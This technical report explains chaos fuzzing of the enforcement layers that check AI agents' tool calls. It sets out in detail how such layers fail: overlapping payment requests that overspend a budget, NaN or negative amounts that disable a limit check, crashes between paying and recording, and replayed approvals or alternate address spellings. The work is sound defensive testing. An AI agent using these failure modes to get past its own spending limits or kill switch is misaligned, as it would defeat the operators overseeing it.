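# Chaos fuzzing of runtime safety enforcement layers for AI agents

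## What an enforcement layer does and what chaos fuzzing tests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. Each action is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The model can misinterpret its task, and an attacker can steer it with text planted in a document (prompt injection), so operators put an enforcement layer between the model and the tools. This software checks each proposed action and allows or refuses it before it takes effect.

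Chaos fuzzing tests the enforcement layer. A test program sends the layer many randomized requests while making parts of the system crash, stall or misreport. After each step, it checks that every safety rule still holds. The test program usually proposes actions in place of the agent's model, which is not under test.

### The path of one tool call

Take an agent that pays invoices under a limit of $100 a day. It has already spent $80 when it proposes a payment of $30. The layer intercepts the call before the payment service receives it. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe what follows as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The layer holds a state s, here the $80 already spent. It works out the state that the call t would lead to,

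s′ = Δ(s, t),

where Δ is the rule for how a call changes the state. It then applies a policy Π, which maps every state to Allow or Block. The projected total is $110, so Π returns Block. The layer withholds the call, throws the projection away so that the recorded total stays at $80, and sends the agent an explanation that it can use to try something else. For a payment of $15 the tool would have run, and $95 would have become the new recorded total.

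Working systems are more complicated than this. *Agentao* (2026) can ask a human instead of allowing or denying an action. Its policy also has several sources, and some hard prohibitions come before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission written later cannot override them. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) denies an action whenever two rules disagree about it. It can also add a credential to a web request when it releases the request, so the agent does not need to hold the password.

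Enforcement layers also differ in where they intercept an agent's actions. *guardscope* (2026) describes gateways on the network between the tools and the harness, the program that runs the model and dispatches its calls. Their rules are written as code in policy languages such as Rego and Cedar. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at a lower level, on system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system to open a file or a connection. A gateway may receive only the agent's request to run a script, while a check on system calls covers each file that the script opens. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) concede in *VIGIL* that their own monitor of tool calls cannot observe what happens inside an opaque script.

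Computer security has an older name for a component of this kind, the reference monitor, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues trace to work by Anderson in 1972. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists the three properties that the classical definition requires: every action of consequence must pass through the monitor (complete mediation), and the monitor must be tamper-proof and simple enough to analyze and test. Many enforcement layers don't meet this definition. For example, if a check runs inside the agent's own Python process, any other code in that process can replace it. A safety kernel avoids this problem because it is a small, separate component that the agent cannot modify. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes one built as its own process.

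When a layer cannot finish checking an action, it is fail-closed if the action does not go ahead and fail-open if it does. Dobrin and Chmiel require failing closed at two levels. For a single request, an unreachable layer, an error or an unreadable reply must lead to refusal. For the system as a whole, the agent must not start without a working layer and must halt its consequential actions if the layer disappears. A crashed layer cannot refuse anything, so failing closed depends partly on the code that calls it, which must block the action if it gets no reply. Failing closed can reduce availability, because an attacker who can overload the layer can stop the agent's work.

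### Where the layer keeps its state

Much of chaos fuzzing looks for damage to stored state, and budget records like the $80 in the example are the simplest case. *ToolFence* (2026) keeps budgets in a transactional ledger, which applies a group of changes completely or not at all. It checks each call and reserves the budget for it in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous calls cannot both use the last of the allowance.

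The order in which an enforcement layer runs a tool and records the spending affects safety. If an implementation runs the tool first, a crash before it commits the new total can leave the recorded total at $80 despite a further $15 payment, so the agent can overspend. *Agenra* (2026) charges the quota when it admits a call and never refunds it, even if the tool fails or its outcome is unknown. This may use up some of the budget on actions that never happened, but it errs toward underspending.

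Approvals are also stored state. In *Agenra*, the agent may request actions but may not issue approvals or change the policy. Dobrin and Chmiel give each authorization an expiry time and a single-use number so that an agent cannot reuse an old one, which means the layer must store the numbers it has already received. The kill switch is an operator-controlled setting that makes the layer refuse everything. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the operator uses it by setting a ceiling on the agent's autonomy to zero.

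Finally, the layer keeps a record of past actions. Dobrin and Chmiel's layer writes every allowed action to a signed, append-only log, which outsiders can use to verify afterwards what it permitted. Li and colleagues' layer needs the history to decide whether to allow an action. One of their rules requires an agent to validate a file before another step uses it, and no single call shows whether the validation took place. If a restart erases the history, the layer can no longer check whether the agent followed that rule.

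An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches, such as "total spending never exceeds the limit". The layer evaluates its policy using its own records, while the tester checks the invariant against the actual outcome. The two agree as long as the policy is complete and the records are true. *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. After the crash described above, even a correct policy can approve a forbidden payment because the record is wrong.

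### Coded rules and model verdicts

Everything so far assumes a deterministic layer, one that applies coded rules. According to NVIDIA, the advantage of this kind of control is that the same policy and the same verified state always lead to the same decision. Other layers use a language model or a trained classifier to decide. *AgentBouncer* combines the two approaches, using a fixed profile for the clear cases and a model to judge whether each remaining request is necessary and safe. The system then stores the model's decision for the rest of the run. The model can also extend a permission from one resource to everything under a parent folder, so one mistaken approval may cover many files.

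Coded rules do not remove the uncertainty if they depend on a classifier's output. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a rule against sending an outside service any text that refers to a protected company. A classifier estimates the probability of such a reference as 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for another. The monitor applies a cut-off of 0.50 to each message, so it treats both as harmless and allows the call. Yet the probability that at least one of them refers to the company is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70. They propose bounding the risk of the whole action before applying the cut-off.

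Chaos fuzzing suits coded rules better than model-based checks, since a failing run is most useful when a developer can repeat it exactly. If the enforcement layer uses a model, the tester can replace it with a stub that returns "allow", "deny", nonsense or nothing. This can show whether the code around the model stays within its budgets and fails closed, but not whether the model's judgement is good.

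### Four older methods

Fuzzing is named after fuzz, a random character generator that Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison wrote. Miller was working over a telephone line during a storm when line noise added stray characters to his commands and crashed standard UNIX programs. He made random input a project for his graduate class in 1988, according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1990) reports the results: random characters crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each system. The test was crude, since a program passed unless it crashed or hung. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing more broadly, as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program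 expects. Under this definition, the test can check for violations of any security rule, as long as they can be observed in a run.

Fault injection means deliberately causing a crash, delay, lost message or corrupted reply during a test. Early software tools for it imitated hardware faults. *A Praise for Defensive Programming* (2018) mentions DOCTOR, which injected memory, processor and communication faults, and FINE, which traced how errors spread through the UNIX kernel. Engineers traditionally ran such tests offline to see whether a program's error handling worked. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) came close to combining fault injection with fuzzing. They added a simulated memory shortage to their random-input tests, and the shortage crashed almost half of the programs they tried it on.

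Property-based testing comes from functional programming. Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck, a Haskell library, in 2000. The programmer writes a property that should hold for all inputs, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original, and the library searches for a counterexample among random inputs. Later versions also shrink a failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

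Chaos engineering moved fault injection onto live systems. The hosting company phoenixNAP credits Netflix with introducing it and dates Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a tool that causes failures at random places and times, to 2010. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) sets out the working rules: state a hypothesis about normal behavior, base the faults on real events, experiment in production, automate the experiments, and keep the side effects small. Choosing the faults is the hard part because, according to ACM Queue, there are far too many possible combinations to test, so the method has relied on experts who study a system and guess where it is weak.

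A chaos fuzzer draws requests and faults at random, as Miller drew characters, and checks the outcome against stated properties, as QuickCheck does. It can drop the rule about production and run on a test copy, because a test in production could send real payments. Another advantage of a test copy, according to the documentation of Moonpool, a simulation framework, is that a network failure that happens once a month in production can happen every few seconds in simulation.

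### The fuzzer's loop

In outline, a chaos fuzzer does the following.

```
repeat until the time budget runs out:
    seed    <- a fresh random number
    layer   <- a new copy in a known starting state
    history <- empty
    repeat up to N times:
        op    <- generate an operation, using seed
        fault <- choose a fault or none, using seed
        run op on layer while injecting fault
        add (op, fault) to history
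        if any invariant does not hold:
            save seed and shrink(history)
            end this run
```

The seed is a number that determines all of the fuzzer's random choices. Using the same seed again reproduces the run, provided that the system under test adds no randomness or timing variation of its own. (In much of the fuzzing literature, including the survey by Manès and colleagues, a seed is a sample input that the fuzzer modifies.) The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether a run broke an invariant.

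Suppose the payment layer starts a run with nothing spent and saves its total only after the payment service accepts a payment. The fuzzer generates two hundred random operations, including a $60 payment, and randomly selects a crash just after the service accepts that payment. The layer restarts with a recorded total of zero, so it allows another $60 payment some operations later. The simulated payment service has now received $120 against a limit of $100, which violates the invariant. An oracle that relied on the layer's own ledger would miss the violation, because the ledger shows only $60. The fuzzer then shrinks the failing sequence by removing operations and rerunning the rest, keeping each cut that preserves the failure, until two payments and one crash remain.

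### What the name covers

In this report, "chaos fuzzing" means testing an enforcement layer with randomized requests and randomized faults, and judging the results against safety invariants. The term is used loosely elsewhere. Uttarala's *Breaking Valkey on Purpose*, a 2026 conference talk from Amazon Web Services, applies it to a tool that tests a distributed database with much the same loop. A single integer determines the cluster, the operations and the failures. The tool then runs seven checks, on matters such as whether stored data survives, and exports a failing run as a file that developers can replay.

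Work under similar names often lacks one of these parts. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on chaos testing exercises a policy engine, and one of its scripts checks a true invariant by making thirty calls against a budget of twenty and printing whether the engine allowed more than twenty. But the scenarios are scripted, and the delays and errors are injected into a simulated tool outside the engine. The tests never crash the engine halfway through a decision. *No Attack Required* (2026) presents a real fuzzer, but it feeds inputs to the agent and looks for cases where the agent's skills (its packaged instructions and tools) break their own specification.

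Chaos fuzzing is most easily confused with testing how well an agent copes with broken tools. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a plugin that makes an agent's tools time out, return network errors or deliver corrupted data, and that can also replace the model's output with a refusal or malformed text. It scores how clearly the agent tells the user about the failure, how much of the task it still completes, and how sensibly it tries to recover. A chaos fuzzer injects similar faults but tests whether the enforcement layer still enforces its rules. For example, an agent that retries a payment after a timeout and finishes the job may score well for recovery, but if the first payment had gone through and the second took the total over the limit, the enforcement layer has failed.

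## Why unit tests miss some safety violations

An enforcement layer can pass all its unit tests and still break its safety rules. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on inputs its author chose and compares the result with the one the author expected. Developers tend to rely on unit tests first because they are quick and a failing one usually shows where the faulty code is.

### A payment gate that passes its tests

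The payment gate below is a stripped-down enforcement layer with a kill switch and a spending limit of $100.

```
request(amount):
    if kill_switch is on: refuse
    spent <- read stored total
    if spent + amount > 100: refuse
    pay(amount)
    write stored total <- spent + amount
```

The gate's developer writes three unit tests. The first requests $60 with nothing yet spent and checks that the gate pays. The second then requests another $50 and checks that the gate refuses, because the total would reach $110. The third turns on the kill switch and checks that the gate refuses every request. All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the gate's code, so a coverage tool would report 100%.

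The payment service must never pay out more than $100 in total. The gate can still break this invariant if two requests overlap, an amount is not an ordinary number, or the gate crashes at the wrong moment.

### Two requests at once

Suppose an agent sends two requests for $60, A and B, at the same moment. The gate handles each in three steps: it reads the total and checks it against the limit, it pays, and it writes the new total. The steps may alternate like this:

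| Step | Request A | Request B | Stored total | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $0, passes the check | | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | | reads $0, passes the check | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | pays $60 | | $0 | $60 |
| 4 | | pays $60 | $0 | $120 |
| 5 | writes $60 | | $60 | $120 |
| 6 | | writes $60 | $60 | $120 |

The stored total ends at $60 because each request added its own $60 to the zero it had read. The gate would therefore allow another $40.

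To count the possible orderings, note that each request's own steps stay in sequence. Choosing which three of the six positions belong to A therefore settles the whole ordering, and there are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose. The gate refuses B only if B reads the total after A has written it. Reading is B's first step and writing is A's last, so all of A must come before all of B. By the same argument, the gate refuses A only if all of B comes first. That leaves 2 safe orderings, the serial ones, and 18 in which the gate pays out $120. A unit test that sends one request, waits for the answer and then sends the next only ever runs a serial ordering.

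The number of orderings grows quickly with the number of requests. Three requests for $60 have 1,680 orderings, and the only safe ones are the 60 in which one request finishes all three steps before either of the others starts.

The gate's failure rate in production depends on how often requests overlap, and it may differ from 18 in 20 because the orderings are not equally likely. If the gate takes 0.2 seconds from reading to writing, two requests that arrive at independent random moments within the same hour overlap about once in 9,000 cases. If the agent sends both at once, they may overlap nearly every time.

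*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives a small example of the second situation. Three child agents shared a budget of $0.0006 for calls to a language model. Each child checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. While one child waited for the model's reply, Python's scheduler let the next one run, and that child read the same unspent budget. In each of 30 trials, all three calls went ahead and together cost $0.00069. When Khan added a lock that made each child check the budget and reserve its share in one indivisible step, none of 30 trials went over budget.

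Scheduling was practically deterministic, so the 30 trials are nearly one trial repeated. They show how the failure happens but don't measure how often it does. The same faulty code stayed within budget when the budget was large enough for all three calls, so even a unit test that sends requests in parallel can pass if its limit is generous. Khan wrote the faulty code for the experiment, but also assigned to this pattern 11 of 110 catalog entries taken from the public issue trackers of agent frameworks. That count is approximate because a second rater agreed only moderately on which mechanism each entry belonged to.

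*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, distinguishes preflight checks from reservations. A preflight check rejects an operation that would exceed the budget but sets nothing aside. Before an operation starts, a reservation records the most of the budget it could use. The payment gate's mistake is that it has only a preflight check.

The kill-switch test has a similar gap. It turns the switch on before sending any request, so it does not cover the case where an operator turns the switch on after the gate has checked it but before the gate pays.

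### An amount that is not a number

Floating-point arithmetic, which programs usually use to handle fractions, includes a value called NaN ("not a number") for results with no numerical value, such as zero divided by zero. NaN can enter a request in fairly ordinary ways. Python's standard JSON parser accepts it by default, and adding a missing amount to a number in JavaScript produces it.

Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, and "greater than" is false whenever one side is NaN. If a request for NaN arrives, the gate evaluates 0 + NaN > 100, which is false, so it does not refuse. It calls the payment service and, unless that call raises an error, writes NaN as the new total. From then on, the comparison is false for every request, so the gate allows any amount. This happens even if the payment service paid nothing for the NaN request.

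The developer could instead have written the check to pay only if spent + amount ≤ 100, which would refuse NaN. The two versions behave identically for every ordinary number, so no unit test with ordinary amounts can distinguish them. *Teralizer* (2025) has a smaller example. A function that returns the absolute value of x should leave x unchanged whenever x ≥ 0. If someone changes that condition to x = 0, the function gives wrong answers for positive numbers but still passes a test that the absolute value of 0 is 0. A test with many inputs would catch that change. For the payment gate, the inputs would have to include NaN, which a random generator may rarely produce unless its author adds it deliberately.

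*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a similar bug in a Python library that gives an agent a budget and lets it hand part of that budget to another agent. The library subtracts the handed-over amount from the parent agent's allowance so that it can't be spent twice. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with an allowance of 100 could hand over −50 and end up with 150. The next version requires every amount to be finite and non-negative, which also rules out NaN. A request for −$50 also passes the payment gate's check, and if the payment service doesn't reject it, the stored total falls by $50.

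Both bugs can result from ordinary programming errors. The arithmetic is correct for the amounts the developer had in mind, but the code never checks that the amount it receives is one of them.

### A crash between paying and recording

The gate can also overspend after a crash because it pays before it writes the new total. A crash between the two steps leaves the stored total too low, even if every request runs alone and every amount is valid.

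The developer's tests miss this failure because they call the gate and wait for it to finish. They may also replace the payment service with a stub that always succeeds immediately. To expose the failure, a test must stop the gate between two particular lines, restart it from its stored data and send another request.

The difficulty arises because the payment and the record are in different systems. *Agent libOS* explains more generally that if the accounting fails after an action has had an outside effect, the failure cannot undo that effect. It therefore stores a reservation before the action starts, so that a record of the unfinished action survives for recovery.

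### Reproducing a failure and finding it

Each unit test sets the inputs, the order of events and any failures in advance, and most include no failures. The test's author can cover only the cases they think of. Often the same person wrote the code, so a case they overlooked there is likely to be missing from the tests too.

Each of the payment gate's three failures can be tested in a few lines, but it is hard for a developer to know that these tests are needed. For the overlap, a stub payment service can send the second request to the gate before it answers the first. For NaN, the test passes NaN. For the crash, the stub records the payment and raises an error that ends the call, and the test then starts a new gate from the stored total.

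A study of real failures provides good evidence both for and against the claim that unit tests miss serious failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures from the projects' issue trackers, had two people classify each one separately, and reproduced 73 by hand. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

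Of these 48 catastrophic failures, 44 (92%) came from faulty error handling, in which the software detected a nonfatal error and then handled it incorrectly. The share among the other 150 failures was 25%. Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty, only logged the error, shut down the whole cluster over a minor error, or still contained a note such as "TODO". In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the bug. In one case, HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large when it deleted the record of the old part and then failed to create the new ones. The handler only logged the error, so users lost data.

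Enforcement layers have error handlers too, for cases such as a policy service timing out or a ledger returning an error, and these handlers determine whether the layer is fail-closed. A coverage tool can show that no test has run such a handler, but it can't detect the problem in the payment gate, because the necessary code doesn't exist.

In the same study, Yuan and colleagues also found that unit tests could reproduce 153 of the 198 failures (77%), which is a strong argument for unit testing. This figure is for the whole sample, not just the catastrophic failures. One reason is that 74% of the failures were deterministic, so the right sequence of events always triggered them. Another is that 98% could occur on three machines or fewer.

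"Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures" uses the term "unit test" broadly. Its example test starts a small HBase cluster of three processes, begins recovering one server's data, makes that server start a new log, writes data to it, assigns a replacement server and then counts the surviving writes. Whoever wrote the test already knew which events to combine and in what order. In the study, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and the order mattered in 88% of those. A developer with a bug report can write such a test, but someone is much less likely to have written it before the failure. So unit tests can reproduce most of the failures even though they didn't catch them beforehand.

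About 90% of the failures needed no more than three events. With ten kinds of event, there are 1,000 ordered sequences of three, too many to test by hand but very few for a fuzzer. When the fuzzer finds a failing sequence, the developer can keep it as a unit test.

Yuan and colleagues were less optimistic about random testing, and doubted that injecting more random errors would find many of the remaining bugs. The failures they studied had already escaped both unit tests and random error injection. Many events must also meet specific conditions, such as a write to one particular block of data, which makes the real number of combinations far larger than 1,000. Another 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. The researchers recommended starting from each error handler and designing a test that reaches it, along with code review and a simple tool that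 scans for suspicious handlers. Their own tool would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java.

This is a serious objection to chaos fuzzing, though it has less force for a small enforcement layer. The payment gate stores only one number and a switch, and it can fail after two requests and one crash, so a random search has only a short sequence to find. A layer with approvals, expiry times and several budgets is more like the systems in the study. The study also sampled only failures that reached users, so it cannot show how many bugs random injection had already removed, and it credits such tools with large improvements in reliability.

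None of the study's 198 failures depended on a particular value in the user's data, which suggests that bugs like the NaN failure are rare in storage systems. But those systems mostly store the data they receive, whereas the payment gate does arithmetic with it. The overlap failure is an atomicity violation, in which other work runs between steps that should have happened as one. The 13 atomicity violations in the sample were among the hardest failures to reproduce, and the researchers had to insert delays into the code by hand to trigger them. A test for this kind of bug needs to control the scheduling, whether a person or a fuzzer chose the inputs.

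### Measured comparisons

A search found no controlled comparison of fuzzing with unit tests on an agent enforcement layer. The claim that fuzzing finds bugs that unit tests miss is common. Runtime Verification makes it in *The Engineered Chaos Bugs Fear* (2026), but the company sells fuzzing and supports the claim with anecdotes.

The closest evidence from an agent enforcement layer comes from Dobrin and Chmiel, who moved their safety kernel from Python to Rust. They replayed generated requests against the new version to check that its behavior had not changed. Before each code change, they ran only a sample of the requests. They later added a daily run of all 570 against the live system, and the first run caught nine discrepancies that the sampled check had missed. Some involved malformed requests, and others involved the order of the kernel's checks. Some of the nine may not have been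 kernel bugs, since one of Dobrin and Chmiel's categories for them was an outdated test expectation. The result supports running more cases against the live system, but neither run consisted of ordinary unit tests, so it does not show how unit tests compare with replaying generated requests.

Outside agent software, researchers have compared unit tests with property-based tests by planting small faults, called mutants, in a program and counting how many each set of tests detects. The results favor unit tests. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, planted 366 mutants in an air traffic control simulator. The hand-written tests caught 64 that the property-based tests missed, and the reverse was true of only 3. Canedo attributes much of this gap to properties that took their expected values from the code under test. When a mutant changed the code, the expected value changed with it, and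 the test still passed. The property-based tests, however, caught 6 to 33 times as many mutants per test. These numbers come from one system, and the same person wrote both sets of tests.

Canedo also reports a larger study by Ravi and Coblenz of 40 Python projects, in which the tests detected 1,610 mutants in total. Unit tests detected 1,365 of them and property-based tests detected 467, so the unit tests missed 245 mutants that the property-based tests detected.

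Mutants only partly resemble the payment gate's failures. A mutation tool typically changes an operator or deletes a statement in existing code, and ordinary sequential tests can often detect the difference. It cannot remove a lock or NaN check that the developer never wrote, and detecting a mutant does not normally require a crash. The comparisons are therefore good evidence against replacing unit tests with random ones, but weak evidence about how well either method finds overlaps and crashes.

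*SAFuzz* (2026) offers some support for using both fuzzing and unit tests. Its fuzzer detected 67.3% of the bugs in algorithmic code written by AI, and adding unit tests raised that to 79.5%.

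## Generating requests and sequences of operations

A fuzzer can only find failures triggered by inputs that its generator can produce. If the generator for the payment gate never sends NaN, the fuzzer will miss the NaN failure however long it runs. Whoever writes the generator has to decide which kinds of input to include and how often to send each.

### What fuzzers send

The table lists the inputs that a fuzzer for an enforcement layer typically covers, with the invariant that each could break.

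| Class of input | Examples | Invariant at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limits | Zero, negative amounts, NaN, infinity, amounts just below and just above the limit | Total spending never exceeds the limit |
| Malformed or oversized requests | A missing field, text in place of a number, a very long argument | No action goes ahead unless the layer could check the whole request |
| Equivalent spellings of a path or name | One file or network address written in several ways | Every spelling of the same resource gets the same decision |
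| Expired or replayed approvals | An approval that is out of date, already used or attached to a changed request | An approval permits one action, once, before its expiry time |
| Conflicting policies | Overlapping rules that allow and forbid the same action | A matching prohibition always wins, and the layer refuses anything that no rule allows |
| Mixed sequences | Requests, approvals, policy changes and kill-switch use in random order | No action starts while the kill switch is on, and a policy change never restores a spent budget |

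The conflicting-policies invariant comes from the documentation of the policy language Cedar. Other layers may resolve conflicts differently, so the tester has to take the invariant from the layer's own rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) adds that the order of the policies must not affect the decision. A fuzzer can test this by shuffling the policies and repeating the request.

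Cedar's developers also ran into the spelling problem, because their production engine accepted octal numbers in network addresses and their reference model did not. Some software treats a leading zero as a sign of octal and reads 010 as 8, while other software reads it as 10. If an enforcement layer and a tool read the same address differently, the layer may approve a connection to one machine while the tool connects to another.

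To test approvals, the tester needs to know exactly what the layer guarantees. *Agenra* rejects an old approval if the agent has since edited the message. It also rejects the approval if the agent has generated the message again, even with identical text, because each approval belongs to one stored value.

*Agenra* also contains an example of a failure that only a sequence of requests can reveal. A task is allowed to delete file A once and file B once. The layer searches its permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. The outcomes for the possible pairs of requests are as follows.

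| Requests | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | B refused |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A | Second refused | Both allowed |
| B, then B | Second refused | Second refused |

After the change, the agent can delete A twice, and it can no longer do the legitimate job if it starts with A. Any single request to a fresh copy of the layer gives the same result before and after the change, so the fuzzer has to send at least two requests to the same copy to detect the difference.

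### Uniform random values

The simplest generator draws each value independently, with every value in a range equally likely. If it draws amounts between $0 and $200, it never produces NaN, because NaN does not lie between any two numbers.

This generator also wastes most of its requests. Suppose the gate starts with nothing spent and handles 300 of them one at a time. It accepts the first with probability 1/2. Each payment then uses up part of the budget, and the probability that the gate accepts the kth request works out at

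(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) / k.

Over 300 requests, the gate makes about 5.6 payments on average and refuses the other 294 or so, nearly all for the same reason.

A generator can instead choose all 64 bits of a floating-point number at random. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent and 52 hold the fraction. The value is NaN if all 11 exponent bits are 1 and the fraction is not zero, which happens about once in 2¹¹ = 2,048 draws. The chance of at least one NaN in 300 requests is

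1 − (1 − 1/2,048)³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%.

Raising this to 95% takes about 6,100 requests. A fast fuzzer can send that many, but the generator produces few ordinary payments. Half of its amounts are negative, and only about one in 300 is between one cent and $100.

It is more efficient to mix the two. A generator that emits NaN 1% of the time and otherwise draws from $0 to $200 produces at least one NaN in 300 requests with probability

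1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Once the gate has stored the NaN, it allows every amount, and one or two more draws are usually enough to take the payments past the $100 spending limit.

General-purpose fuzzers already use special values in this way. Manès and colleagues list three fuzzers that insert numbers such as 0, −1 and 1. The fuzzer deserves credit for finding the NaN failure even though its author had to put NaN on the list, because the author only needs to know that NaN often causes trouble. The author can also use the same list on every program. A developer writing the equivalent unit test, by contrast, has to suspect this particular check.

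### Mutating valid requests

Random data rarely forms a valid request. Manès and colleagues give the example of a program that does something only if a 32-bit input equals 42, which a random guess achieves once in 2³² tries, or about once in 4.3 billion. A mutation-based fuzzer avoids much of this difficulty by starting from a request that the layer accepts:

1. Pick a valid request from a stored collection.
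2. Change a small part of it, for example by flipping some bits, adding a small number to the amount, or deleting or duplicating a field.
3. Send the result, and go back to step 1.

Another common change copies a piece of one example into another. This is useful for testing approvals, because copying an approval from one payment to another attaches it to the wrong request. It is hard to set a general rule for how much of an example to change. Work on SymFuzz, a fuzzer covered in the survey by Manès and colleagues, showed that results depend heavily on the proportion of bits flipped and that no single proportion suits every program.

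If the enforcement layer verifies a request's signature before it does anything else, nearly every mutated request fails there and the rest of the code goes untested. Fuzzers for file formats have the same problem with checksums, which TaintScope handles by patching the check out of the program. Someone testing their own enforcement layer can more simply give the fuzzer a test key and let it re-sign most requests after changing them. The fuzzer should leave the old signature on a few requests to test the signature check itself.

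### Grammars and types

A grammar-based fuzzer builds requests from rules that describe the valid format. A rule might define a payment as a recipient, an amount and an optional approval, with other rules defining each part. The fuzzer starts with the top rule and makes random choices until it has a complete request.

A correctly formatted request can still be a poor test. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that if they generated Cedar policies, stored data and requests independently, the policies would mostly refer to users or attributes that did not exist, so the tests would exercise little besides error handling. Their generator therefore first creates a schema, which defines the types of user, resource and action, then stored data that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that refer to that data.

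Conditions with no type errors leave much of the error handling untested, so the team built a second generator that allows type errors. They hoped it could replace the first, because their fuzzing tool favors inputs that reach new code and might have shifted toward well-typed conditions on its own. That did not happen, and the typed generator produced more complicated inputs and found bugs faster, so they kept both.

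Disselkoen and colleagues run each test for six hours a day, which gives millions of inputs for most tests. Fuzzing had found 21 bugs by the time they published, none of them by sending random bytes to the parser. They also list nine bugs that fuzzing missed. Three were in parts of the software that no test called. Three more required malformed input, which their generators could not produce because they always build a syntactically correct policy. The generators could have produced inputs that triggered the last three, but never did. Mutation could cover some of the malformed cases, which is a reason to use it alongside a grammar.

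### Code coverage and accumulated state

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input runs. It keeps inputs that reach new code, mutates them further and discards the rest. Microsoft (2026) says it continuously fuzzes its agent governance toolkit with ClusterFuzzLite, a service for running fuzzers of this type.

Coverage helps when a program makes a series of checks on one input, because each check that the input passes leads to new code. It helps much less with the payment gate, because requests like those in its three unit tests already run every line. A request for NaN then runs the same lines as a request for $60, and a sequence that brings the total to $99.99 runs the same lines as one that stops at $10. Since neither the NaN request nor the $99.99 sequence reaches new code, the fuzzer doesn't keep them to build on, and from then on it does little more than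 random testing.

*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same weakness with H2O, a web server. A client must send a header before it sends data. If the fuzzer first sends them in the wrong order, it still runs the code that receives each one, so the correct order may later seem to add nothing. But the correct order is a much better starting point, because the server processes data only after it has received a header. A payment that requires an approval depends on it in the same way.

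Their fuzzer, SGFuzz, adds feedback about state. Programs often record their current stage in a variable with named values, such as IDLE or RECV_BODY. SGFuzz finds these variables in the source code and records the sequence of values that each test produces. It keeps a test that produces a new sequence, even if the test runs no new code, and gives more time to rarely visited states. In experiments on eight protocol implementations, it covered 33 times as many state sequences as LibFuzzer, the coverage-guided fuzzer it extends. It reproduced known state-dependent bugs only about twice as fast, so most of the extra sequences evidently did not lead to those bugs. It also found 12 new bugs.

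SGFuzz would not help much with the payment gate, whose most important state is a running total rather than a named stage. IJON, another fuzzer, lets the programmer mark the state that matters, usually with a line or two of code, according to *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024). The gate's developer could report to IJON whether the stored total is negative, zero, up to $50, between $50 and $100, exactly $100 or NaN. With the kill switch either on or off, these six cases give 12 states. IJON would then treat the first NaN as a discovery, and would keep and extend the sequence that produced it.

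The groups need to be fairly coarse. If the developer reported the exact total in cents, there would be about 10,000 ordinary values, and almost every sequence would look new. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) warns that overly sensitive feedback makes a fuzzer save too many tests. It proposes replacing hand-picked state with likely invariants, which are relations between variables that held in earlier runs.

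A formal model of the system can also supply the states. In *Model-Guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems*, Gulcan, Ozkan and colleagues (2024) run a random sequence of events on the real software and then repeat it on a simplified model. If the sequence reaches a new state in the model, the fuzzer keeps it and creates variations, for example by swapping two messages. In a small example with three communicating processes, two of the ten possible message orders are enough to reach every state of the model. The method found 12 previously unknown bugs in two implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across machines. The other methods in the comparison missed four of them. The method may miss bugs that lie in details the model leaves out.

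### Sequences from a model of permitted operations

A model can also choose the next operation. This is stateful generation, and for an enforcement layer it is probably the most useful of these methods, because it can build the mixed sequences in the last row of the first table. In outline, it works like this:

```
model <- nothing spent, kill switch off, no approvals
repeat up to N times:
    usually choose an operation that the model permits now
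    sometimes choose one that it forbids
    fill in the arguments from the model
    send the operation to the layer
    update the model
```

The model makes unlikely inputs easy to produce. If approvals carry random 128-bit numbers, a fuzzer will almost never guess one, but a stateful generator can take a used approval from its list and send it again. It can also choose payments based on the remaining budget. With $20 left, it might request $19.99, $20 and $20.01, which test the limit far better than most amounts between $0 and $200.

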